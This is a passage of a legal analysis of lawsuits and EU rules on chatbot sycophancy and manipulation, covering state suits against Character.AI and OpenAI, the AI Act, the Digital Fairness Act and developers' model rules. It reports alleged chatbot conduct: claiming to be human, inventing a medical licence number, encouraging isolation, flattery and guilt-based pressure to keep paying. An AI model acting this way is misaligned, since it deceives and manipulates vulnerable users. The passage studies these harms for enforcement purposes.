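The suits state enforcers have filed since January 2026 rely mostly on transcripts, news reports, users' complaints and the companies' own statements. No state enforcer has yet based a public case on controlled tests of flattery or pressure. No court appears to have decided any of these suits, so their claims remain allegations.

### A warning from 42 attorneys general

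Forty-two attorneys general (2025) wrote on 9 December 2025 to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI. They demanded action on "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by flattering users, validating their doubts or fuelling their anger. They defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including "anthropomorphic" outputs, in which a chatbot talks as if it were a person.

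These definitions are broader than the deception test because they don't depend on how a reasonable consumer would interpret the message or whether it affected a choice. They would cover even role-play that the user requested.

The attorneys general called such outputs dark patterns, citing the *DarkBench* study. They were concerned that the companies were violating state laws on product warnings, defective products, children's privacy and "unfair, deceptive, or unconscionable acts and practices". They also linked chatbots to several deaths and to hospitalisations for psychosis. They had made no findings of their own on these harms and relied on press reports, lawsuits and a medical case report.

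They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to 16 safeguards. Several of these would produce the evidence an enforcer needs, such as sycophancy tests before each release, a public log of incidents and a count of complaints. Others would keep revenue targets out of decisions about model safety and put a permanent warning on the screen where users type. The letter can't compel any of this, but a company that received it will struggle to argue later that it didn't know about the problem.

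### Kentucky and Pennsylvania sue Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. The suit was the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company designed its chatbots to make users believe they were talking to a real person. The app carried a disclaimer, but the chatbots could contradict it by telling users they were real. The complaint cites App Store reviews as evidence that the design deceived people. Reviews can show that some users were confused, but not how many.

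Coleman's deception claim is stronger where it relies on the company's own statements about safety. Its website said the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, said in 2023 that it would be very helpful to people who were lonely or depressed. Coleman contrasts these statements with risks the company allegedly never disclosed, including that its chatbots would manipulate users and encourage them to isolate themselves. The company could answer that "should never" describes an aim, not a guarantee, but that would not explain why it left out risks it allegedly knew about.

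Coleman treats simulated empathy mainly as unfairness. He alleges that the company modelled its chatbots' conversations on friendship, empathy and trust, which led children to disclose personal information. He also alleges that the company used those disclosures to improve its model and earn subscription revenue. He calls it "unconscionable" to target children and exploit their psychological vulnerabilities.

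He pleads unfairness under both the older and the modern test, so Kentucky can argue its case under either. For the older test, he alleges conduct that is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", a ground that the FTC gave up decades ago. For the modern test, he alleges a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh.

The most serious allegations come from private lawsuits over two teenagers who died by suicide, neither of whom Coleman identifies as a Kentucky resident. In one of those cases, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 14-year-old boy to engage only with it. To win his own case, Coleman will need to connect such behaviour to the company's business in Kentucky. He may have stronger evidence than the public version of his complaint shows, because it omits passages drawn from documents the company provided under a confidentiality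 agreement.

Character Technologies has said that it "always prioritized safety for all users", and in October 2025 it announced an end to open-ended chats for people under 18. Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman replies that children can get around the restriction with a false birth date, and that the company could reverse a voluntary change at any time. He wants a court order against future deceptive or unfair practices, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presents the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws.

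Pennsylvania brought a much narrower case on 1 May 2026. A state investigator opened a free Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the chatbot told him it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave him an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

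The state brought its case under its Medical Practice Act and made no consumer protection claim. The act forbids people without a licence to present themselves as doctors, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured or what a reasonable user would believe. Under deception law, the company could argue that "You are her patient" tells users they are in a role-play, although an invented licence number weakens that argument. But the act covers only medical credentials, and the petition asks only for an order to stop.

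### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the suits against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over alleged deceptive practices and harm to Floridians. Most of the other state actions came in the autumn.

Forty attorneys general filed a notice in Character Technologies' bankruptcy case on October 14, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several states had investigated the company since 2024 and identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law, which is less than a finding that it broke the law. A buyer could acquire users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships along with the business, and could lift the restrictions on minors. The states reserved the right to oppose any sale.

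When a chatbot company goes bankrupt, federal law generally lets governments continue consumer protection suits against it, but they can't collect money judgments in the ordinary way. Conditions that bind the next owner may therefore protect users better than a large penalty.

Also on 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

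The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports. Some of their allegations have little to do with influence over users, such as Idaho's warning of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" from OpenAI's conduct. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

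OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said that users must be at least 13 and that those under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission. It added that ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. A small group could still be spending hours a day on it, and the states are mainly concerned about vulnerable users.

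OpenAI introduced a separate version of its chatbot for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may have happened before then. That timing could weaken the case for new safeguards, but it wouldn't excuse earlier conduct. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

At the federal level, the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could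 bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not announced that either company broke the law.

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October under its consumer protection laws. It alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

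California followed in November with a suit accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is an old doctrine against unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares, such as public safety. It can cover harm to people who never used the product, which consumer law often can't.

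### Which standards the states have pleaded

| Alleged behaviour | State and company | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots assure users that they are real people | Kentucky, Character.AI | Deception and unfairness |
| The company promises safety and leaves out known risks | Kentucky, Character.AI | Deception and unfairness |
| Chatbots simulate empathy, and the company profits from what children disclose | Kentucky, Character.AI | Unfairness, including unconscionability |
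| A chatbot gives a false medical licence number | Pennsylvania, Character.AI | Medical Practice Act |
| ChatGPT feigns agreement and compassion | Iowa, OpenAI | State consumer protection law |
| ChatGPT discourages teenagers from telling their parents | Arizona, OpenAI | State consumer protection law |
| OpenAI misleads the public about its safety testing | The eight states, OpenAI | State consumer protection laws |

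Kentucky does not plead abusiveness, and news accounts of the suits against OpenAI don't mention it. The lead allegation is usually deception about safety. *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* (Filips, 2026) describes Arizona's case as one about deceptive practices and risks to minors. The Arizona Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, also puts deception in its headline. Leading with deception is sensible for an enforcer because a company's published safety claim is easier to prove than the effect of a conversation.

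Kentucky's unconscionability claim comes closest to an abusiveness claim. Coleman describes children who can't protect themselves and a company that gains data and fees from their weakness. New York's attorney general could plead the same facts as taking unreasonable advantage of users' inability to protect their interests. New York is not a plaintiff in any of these suits. It joined the notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy, but that filing doesn't test the state's new ban on abusive conduct.

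### Whether an unplanned reply is the company's act

Consumer protection laws forbid unfair or deceptive "acts or practices". A provider can argue that a reply nobody at the company wrote, approved or foresaw is neither an act nor a practice.

Coleman answers that Character Technologies controls its model's design, training and safety filters, and deliberately programmed the system to imitate human personalities and emotions. He therefore regards the replies as the company's own. The 42 attorneys general similarly insisted that developers must keep watching for harmful outputs after release and correct them, though they accepted that training on users' approval can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer".

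In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, indicated that a person, rather than an AI agent, "accesses" a computer under the federal hacking law, according to Techdirt. The hard part is deciding which person. The analogy to consumer law is loose, but if courts took the same approach there, a provider could not blame the chatbot, though it could still blame someone else. That might be a user on Character.AI, where users can give a character its name, description and sample dialogue, or a retailer that instructed an assistant to push a product. When ChatGPT answers an ordinary question on OpenAI's own website, however, OpenAI is the obvious party to hold responsible.

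Enforcers can avoid much of this dispute by challenging decisions people made, such as releasing a version that had failed a sycophancy test, ignoring complaints about it or advertising it as safe. Kentucky, for example, alleges that the founders knew Google had declined to release similar chatbots because of safety concerns. If they knew this, they can't easily claim the resulting harm surprised them.

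Intent matters more when a court sets the penalty. Under the Kentucky provisions that Coleman cites, a court can impose up to 2,000 dollars for each wilful violation, but it can order the conduct to stop without finding that it was wilful. The maximum penalty also depends on how the court counts violations. It would be 20 million dollars if the court treated 10,000 misleading conversations as separate wilful violations, but 2,000 dollars if it treated the decision to release the chatbot as a single violation. Coleman does not say which method he favours.

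### Section 230 and content from someone else

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online companies from liability for content that other people provide. Because of it, a social network usually can't be sued over a user's lie. Whether it protects a chatbot's provider depends largely on who supplied the harmful words.

Kentucky argues that the words came from the company because its model generated them. Coleman quotes a *Harvard Law Review* article that considers protection unlikely because the technology itself helps develop the content. That argument is persuasive for a compliment or a plea not to leave, which no third party wrote. It is weaker if an assistant merely repeats a passage from someone else's website or if a user wrote the harmful instruction into a character's description.

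The Pennsylvania case may involve both sources. The petition does not identify who wrote Emilie's description as a doctor of psychiatry. If a user wrote it, the company might claim protection for the description, but the company's own model generated the false licence number in a reply to the investigator.

Enforcers can also challenge a service's design without relying on any particular message. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims that TikTok had built addictive features to keep young people scrolling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). The same reasoning could apply to a companion chatbot trained to prolong conversations.

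Section 230 can bar a claim even when it is framed as deception. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit alleging that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe despite the scam apps in it. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that the judge found the claims barred by Section 230 but let the plaintiffs amend them. A chatbot provider will cite that decision when a state sues over its safety promises. The state can answer that outsiders made the apps in Google's store, whereas the provider's own model produced the harmful replies.

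### The First Amendment and the Garcia ruling

The First Amendment may protect an assistant's words even if the provider is responsible for them. The best-known ruling on this question came from a private suit. Megan Garcia, the mother of the 14-year-old boy in the Kentucky complaint, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts its argument that courts had long rejected negligence and product liability claims against media companies over harmful speech, even where the speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the defendants compared Character.AI's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which are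 a protected form of expression.

Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case on 21 May 2025. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, generates a chatbot's text. In her view, the company had to show how its chatbots resembled other media that the First Amendment protects, not just name those media.

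Enforcers should be careful how they cite this ruling. Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and she let the company assert its users' right to receive whatever speech the chatbots produced, according to a news report published by Middle Tennessee State University. MLex reported that she left the company free to gather evidence and raise the question again, but the parties settled before she could answer it. Her order also doesn't bind state courts or other federal judges.

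Garcia's claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act survived, which is the more useful part of the ruling for consumer protection. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway let this claim and the wrongful death claim continue but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Surviving a motion to dismiss shows that a court can treat harm from a chatbot as a possible consumer law violation, but it is not a finding of liability.

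Free speech advocates think Conway got the question wrong. FIRE, a free speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that governments would gain "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people if the First Amendment didn't protect the systems' output. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling was wrong. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a critic who fears that a government could forbid chatbots to recognise more than two genders.

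The critics are right that an assistant's output needs some protection. People use assistants to learn about politics, religion and medicine, and a state shouldn't be able to dictate the answers just because software wrote them. But this concern, like the objections to the FTC's July 2026 proposal, has little bearing on commercial falsehoods, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, such as a false claim of safety testing.

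Claims about companion chatbots are harder to bring. If a chatbot tells a lonely man "I missed you all day", an enforcer could call the sentence a sales technique, a false statement or a line of fiction. A state would have a better case if it could show that the provider trained its chatbot to say such things because they increased subscription renewals.

The defence is also stronger against an order to redesign the chatbot, which changes what adults can hear, than against an order to refund subscribers or correct an advertisement, which does not restrict their conversations. Character Technologies argued in Garcia's case that her demands would violate its users' right to receive speech. The eight states that want court-ordered safeguards should expect the same argument from OpenAI, especially over any safeguard that also applies to adults.

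### Proving that the assistant caused the harm

A person in crisis usually has other problems, and a provider will argue that those caused the harm. In July 2026 a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His illness may have made him more susceptible to the chatbot, but it also gives OpenAI another explanation for his injury. Transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote and when his messages changed, but not what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently.

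Causation is even harder to prove when a user hurts someone else. A widow sued OpenAI over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also raised a First Amendment defence, which the widow disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

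A state can prove its case more easily if it alleges a smaller injury. Suppose a father pays $9.99 a month for his daughter's Character.AI subscription because the company's website says the product is safe. To prove deception, the state has to show that the safety claim was misleading and likely to affect his decision to pay, but not that a chatbot damaged his daughter's health. The state would recover far less than in a case over the injuries the public cares about, but a court order correcting the safety claim could still protect other families.

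An unfairness claim requires more, because the state must show that the practice caused or is likely to cause substantial injury. An experiment comparing two versions of an assistant would help, but nobody could ethically run one to see whether more users harm themselves. An investigator could instead measure an earlier step toward harm, such as how often each version discourages a simulated teenager from talking to a parent.

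### Influence with nothing for sale

State consumer laws generally cover conduct in trade or commerce. Kentucky's act, for example, bans deceptive practices "in the conduct of any trade or commerce". These laws can cover a free assistant if the provider earns money from its users in other ways. Coleman argues that Character.AI's users gave the company a "monetizable audience and sensitive personal data", and that reasoning would apply to users who never paid for a subscription.

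An attempt to influence those users doesn't necessarily violate the law. Suppose a provider opposes a state ballot measure that would tax data centres, and trains its assistant to argue against the measure whenever users ask how to vote. A woman changes her vote after one of these conversations. She has bought nothing and lost no money, so unfairness law is a poor fit. Deception law doesn't cover her vote because it protects choices about products.

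If the provider had advertised the assistant as politically impartial, the state could bring a deception case over that promise, because impartiality may be why the user chose the product. If the provider made no such promise, the wording of New York's abusiveness ban might still cover its conduct, because the user relied on the assistant to advise her in her own interests and the provider gained a better chance of avoiding a tax. But political argument receives the strongest First Amendment protection, and a newspaper owner may campaign against a tax that would cost the newspaper money. A court would probably not let an attorney general punish the provider for making the same argument.

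A campaign group that offers a free chatbot to win votes, without selling anything or trading in users' data, may be outside consumer law. This gap could matter, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models changed people's views on policy questions more than elite human debaters did. But most state attorneys general are elected politicians, and a law that let them decide which political answers were manipulative would be easy to abuse. Election law is better suited because it can require a provider to disclose who paid for political persuasion without asking a consumer protection office to judge the argument.

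## How European law and developers' own rules draw the line

An AI assistant that changes someone's vote or keeps a lonely person talking may not be selling them anything, so American consumer law may not apply. The European Union's AI Act bans harmful manipulation by AI systems even when nothing is being sold. A separate European consumer law forbids undue influence over customers, and AI developers have written rules against manipulation for their own models.

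### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets each element of the ban, but they don't bind the courts.

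According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an enforcer has to show that the technique materially distorted people's behaviour, or aimed to, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. Material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they otherwise wouldn't have. The enforcer must also show a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

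In the Commission's view, manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The ban can apply even when a person recognises the technique, if they can't resist it. The man who keeps paying for a companion chatbot because it sounds hurt is in that position, and American deception law can't help him.

Ordinary persuasion remains legal. The Commission accepts a system that appeals to emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. A chatbot could meet those conditions if it reminds a user how much he enjoyed last week's language lessons, but not if it falsely claims that it cried after he logged off.

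The ban doesn't require intent, despite the word "purposefully". A provider can escape liability for unintended manipulation only if the effect was incidental and the provider had taken appropriate steps to prevent and limit it. OpenAI would have had mixed evidence of such steps in 2025, since it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days but had not tested for sycophancy before release.

The Commission is more lenient than American law on honest mistakes. It doesn't treat misleading answers caused by hallucination as a prohibited practice if the provider has warned users about them. If an assistant wrongly tells a woman that the provider deletes her files straight away, the answer would probably fall under this exception. Under the FTC's 1983 test, the general warning would do little to help the provider.

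The act exempts research and testing before release but not testing in the real world, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. A company that tries out a guilt-inducing farewell on paying customers therefore can't avoid the ban by calling the trial "research".

### Vulnerable users and the need for significant harm

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission's examples include a therapeutic chatbot that takes advantage of people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products, and an AI toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges.

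The list does not include loneliness or grief. An enforcer could still apply Article 5(1)(a) in a widower's case, because it covers the exploitation of other vulnerabilities, but would have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique.

Both bans require significant harm, which can be financial, physical or psychological. The Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it builds up over time. But the effect on each individual must also be significant. American unfairness law, by contrast, can add up small losses across many customers. The subscriber whose assistant flatters her into keeping a 20-dollar plan would almost certainly have no case under the AI Act, even if the same thing happened to a million others.

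Harm can be hard to prove even when it is serious. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the law is unlikely to prevent damage from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot can reinforce a user's low mood over months, even if each conversation looks insignificant. The Commission's attention to cumulative effects partly answers this objection, because an enforcer can present a year of chats as a whole. The enforcer would still have to separate the chatbot's influence from that of the illness or isolation that led the person to use it.

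Krook also doubts that labelling a chatbot as AI solves the problem, because users can become attached to something they know is artificial. He cites evidence that labels may deepen trust. The experiment in which Cheng and colleagues labelled replies as AI-written supports his main point but not the claim about trust.

### Misleading practices and undue influence

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is closer to American consumer law. It covers misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale, and applies to traders outside the EU that target EU consumers, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes.

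A practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer even with correct information. In either case, it must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. Leaving out important information or hiding a commercial purpose can also be misleading. Transactional decisions include keeping a product as well as buying one. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission also counted continuing to use a free service, for example by scrolling through a feed. On that view, a chatbot that urges a user to send one more message can affect a transactional decision even if the user never pays.

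Aggressive practices include harassment, coercion and undue influence. A trader exerts undue influence by exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The provider of a companion chatbot would argue that it has no power over a user who can close the app. An enforcer could point to the chatbot's knowledge of the user and the attachment it had built over months of conversation.

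Under the directive, enforcers must also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Suppose a widower tells his companion chatbot that he can't face the evenings since his wife died. When he tries to cancel, it replies that he would be losing someone again. This is a strong case of undue influence because the chatbot uses his bereavement to pressure him to keep paying. The provider may argue that none of its staff knew about the death, but that defence would be weak if it had designed the chatbot to remember and use such details.

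Flattery without pressure is hard to classify as undue influence. An enforcer could instead use the directive's general clause, which forbids conduct that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence means the skill and care that people may reasonably expect from a trader, judged by honest market practice and good faith. The subscriber's case would then depend on whether an honest provider would answer a question about cancelling with unfounded praise. This is a better test than whether the compliment was a factual claim, and the enforcer would not have to prove that anyone lost money.

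The average-consumer test is a poor fit for an assistant that adapts to each user. The Future of Privacy Forum makes this point about highly personalised messages. The directive allows an enforcer to consider the average member of a vulnerable group instead, but it defines such groups by infirmity, age or credulity.

Italian authorities have acted against two chatbot companies under laws that overlap with these, though neither case tested how those laws apply to flattery or emotional pressure. In 2025, the data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, 5 million euros over its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks. The competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated whether DeepSeek had adequately warned users that its chatbot could invent facts, and later accepted the company's commitments to improve its warnings.

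### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 to replace the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. It would keep the existing tests and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design, subscriptions and AI agents. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states' governments has taken a position yet, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for certain widespread violations.

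Article 10 would forbid traders to design or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". An enforcer could reasonably say that a company operates its interface manipulatively if its chatbot answers every request to cancel with another plea to stay, though a provider might argue that a chatbot's reply is content and not part of the interface.

The proposal also lists 62 practices that would be unfair in all circumstances, ten of them dark patterns, as Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. One listed practice is presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. If an assistant told a customer that only people who had given up on themselves chose the free plan, an enforcer could rely on the list without measuring the remark's effect. A goodbye is harder to fit into this category, because the user is not refusing an offer.

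Another change would help grieving users by letting an enforcer consider "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair judgement when deciding who counts as vulnerable. At present, such circumstances matter only for aggressive practices. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising doesn't include one.

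Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers. A user would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some or none. If the provider received payment for proposing a contract, or had a conflict of interest with the merchant, the assistant would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation, whatever setting they had chosen. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, compares this to an agent's duty of loyalty.

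The rule would change the result for the man who asks his assistant to book a hotel near his mother's hospital. Abusiveness law would probably let the provider keep its $8 commission on the cheaper hotel without telling him. Under Article 26, the assistant would have to tell him about the commission and wait for his answer. Article 26 excludes financial services, the only services that US federal abusiveness law covers.

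In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. Repeated confirmations could support this argument, because people who see the same notice before every purchase may stop reading it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) also consider it an open question whether the proposal protects users of AI agents well enough.

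### Emotional dependence and the KIDS Act

A second proposal deals directly with dependence, but only for minors. Under Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, AI companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would have to assess this risk before release, and all but the smallest companies would have to monitor it afterwards. The article would not require proof of financial loss or gain.

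In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) doubts that providers can tell where attachment becomes dependence. A companion that remembers a child's bad day and promises to be there tomorrow may be comforting on any single evening, but over months it may also draw the child away from other people. The same design could affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

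By default, chatbots would be unable to reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. That rule is easier to check than a rule about dependence, but limiting memory also makes a chatbot less useful. Roeingh notes that the article doesn't expressly address model training either, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like replies that make a chatbot feel like a friend.

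### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules are broader because they don't depend on harm or a sale. In the version of its constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their capacity to reason. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not flatter users or encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

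The last test separates two users whom American law treats similarly. A student who depends on an assistant to check her Spanish would probably be content to do so if she thought about it. A man who has stopped seeing his brother because his AI companion says it resents the visits would probably not be content, although asking him while he is still attached to it may not settle the question.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The February 2025 version told the assistant not to agree with everything and said it "may politely push back" when a request runs counter to the user's best interests, according to the extract in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026). That version also barred the assistant from using psychological manipulation to pursue its own agenda. In October 2025, OpenAI added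 guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

The flattering answer to the subscriber would violate both companies' rules against sycophancy. But she can't enforce either company's rules, and each company interprets its own and can rewrite them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* objected that publishing the full specification means little without a commitment to keep publishing it. Without that commitment, a company could later adopt a secret version without breaking its word.

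### When a published rule becomes a promise

When a company publishes a rule about its assistant's behaviour, it makes a claim about its product, and an American enforcer can test that claim for deception. The company will answer that the rule describes a goal. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Model Spec "a north star" and say it will keep changing.

That answer is reasonable when a model sometimes flatters users despite the company's efforts. It fails if the company is training the model to flatter, because then even the statement of its goal is false. Guo and Wolfe introduced tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. An enforcer investigating a provider with such tests should ask for the results and ask what the company did about poor ones.

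Under the European directive of 2005, breaking a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers if the trader has said it is bound by the code and the commitment is firm and verifiable, not just aspirational. A provider would dispute that its model rules are such a code, and the "north star" wording would help its case. But a sentence such as "our assistant never takes payment for a recommendation" would be much harder to dismiss as an aspiration.

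If the leading developers all forbid flattery, an enforcer could also cite their published rules against a company that has none, as evidence of honest market practice under the directive's general clause. The argument would be stronger if the developers' models followed these rules.

### Comparing the standards

| Standard | Harm needed? | Gain to the business? | False statement? | Impaired judgement? | Who decides? |
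|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusiveness by unreasonable advantage | No separate proof | Yes | No | Not as such | Enforcers and courts |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, significant | No | No | Yes | Enforcers and courts |
| Directive, misleading practices | No, but a likely effect on a decision | No | No, true information can mislead | No separate test | Enforcers and courts |
| Directive, undue influence | No, but a likely effect on a decision | No | No | Yes, through pressure | Enforcers and courts |
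| Anthropic's constitution | No | No | No | Yes | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No | No | No | In part, through its rule on manipulation | OpenAI |

The AI Act can apply to a provider that gained nothing. If a free chatbot manipulates a depressed user into stopping his medication, an abusiveness claim would require an advantage to the company, while the AI Act would require only the manipulation and the harm. The directive can also apply to pressure on a customer who understands the product and could have left, a situation the American tests handle badly. It would probably decide the widower's case, and its general clause gives the flattered subscriber a better argument than American deception law does.

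Abusiveness law can cover more than European law when a company knowingly profits from a customer's small mistake. Suppose a few hundred users wrongly assume that a 20-dollar plan includes a human tutor, and the provider notices but keeps charging them. Nobody manipulated these customers and none suffered significant harm, so the AI Act doesn't apply. The directive might not help if the average consumer would have understood the offer. Under the CFPB's withdrawn reading of abusiveness, the misunderstanding need not be reasonable or the company's fault, so an enforcer could still challenge the provider's gain.

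None of the laws deals well with a provider that trains its assistant to argue against a tax on data centres. The directive covers only commercial practices, so it doesn't apply to influence on votes. The AI Act covers manipulation outside commerce, but an open, accurate argument is lawful persuasion, and a changed vote may not count as significant harm under the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that political targeting can affect citizens significantly without causing such harm. A developer's rule against hidden agendas would forbid the training, but the developer would be judging its own conduct.

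## Turning the legal tests into conduct rules, with worked cases

A developer that judges its own assistant needs a method that would give an outsider the same result. The American legal tests can provide one if a reviewer applies them in a fixed order to a plainly described practice. New York General Business Law's *§ 349. Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026) bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices and covers any product or service, so the verdicts below assume that New York law applies and that the attorney general is deciding whether to sue.

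### Four questions in order

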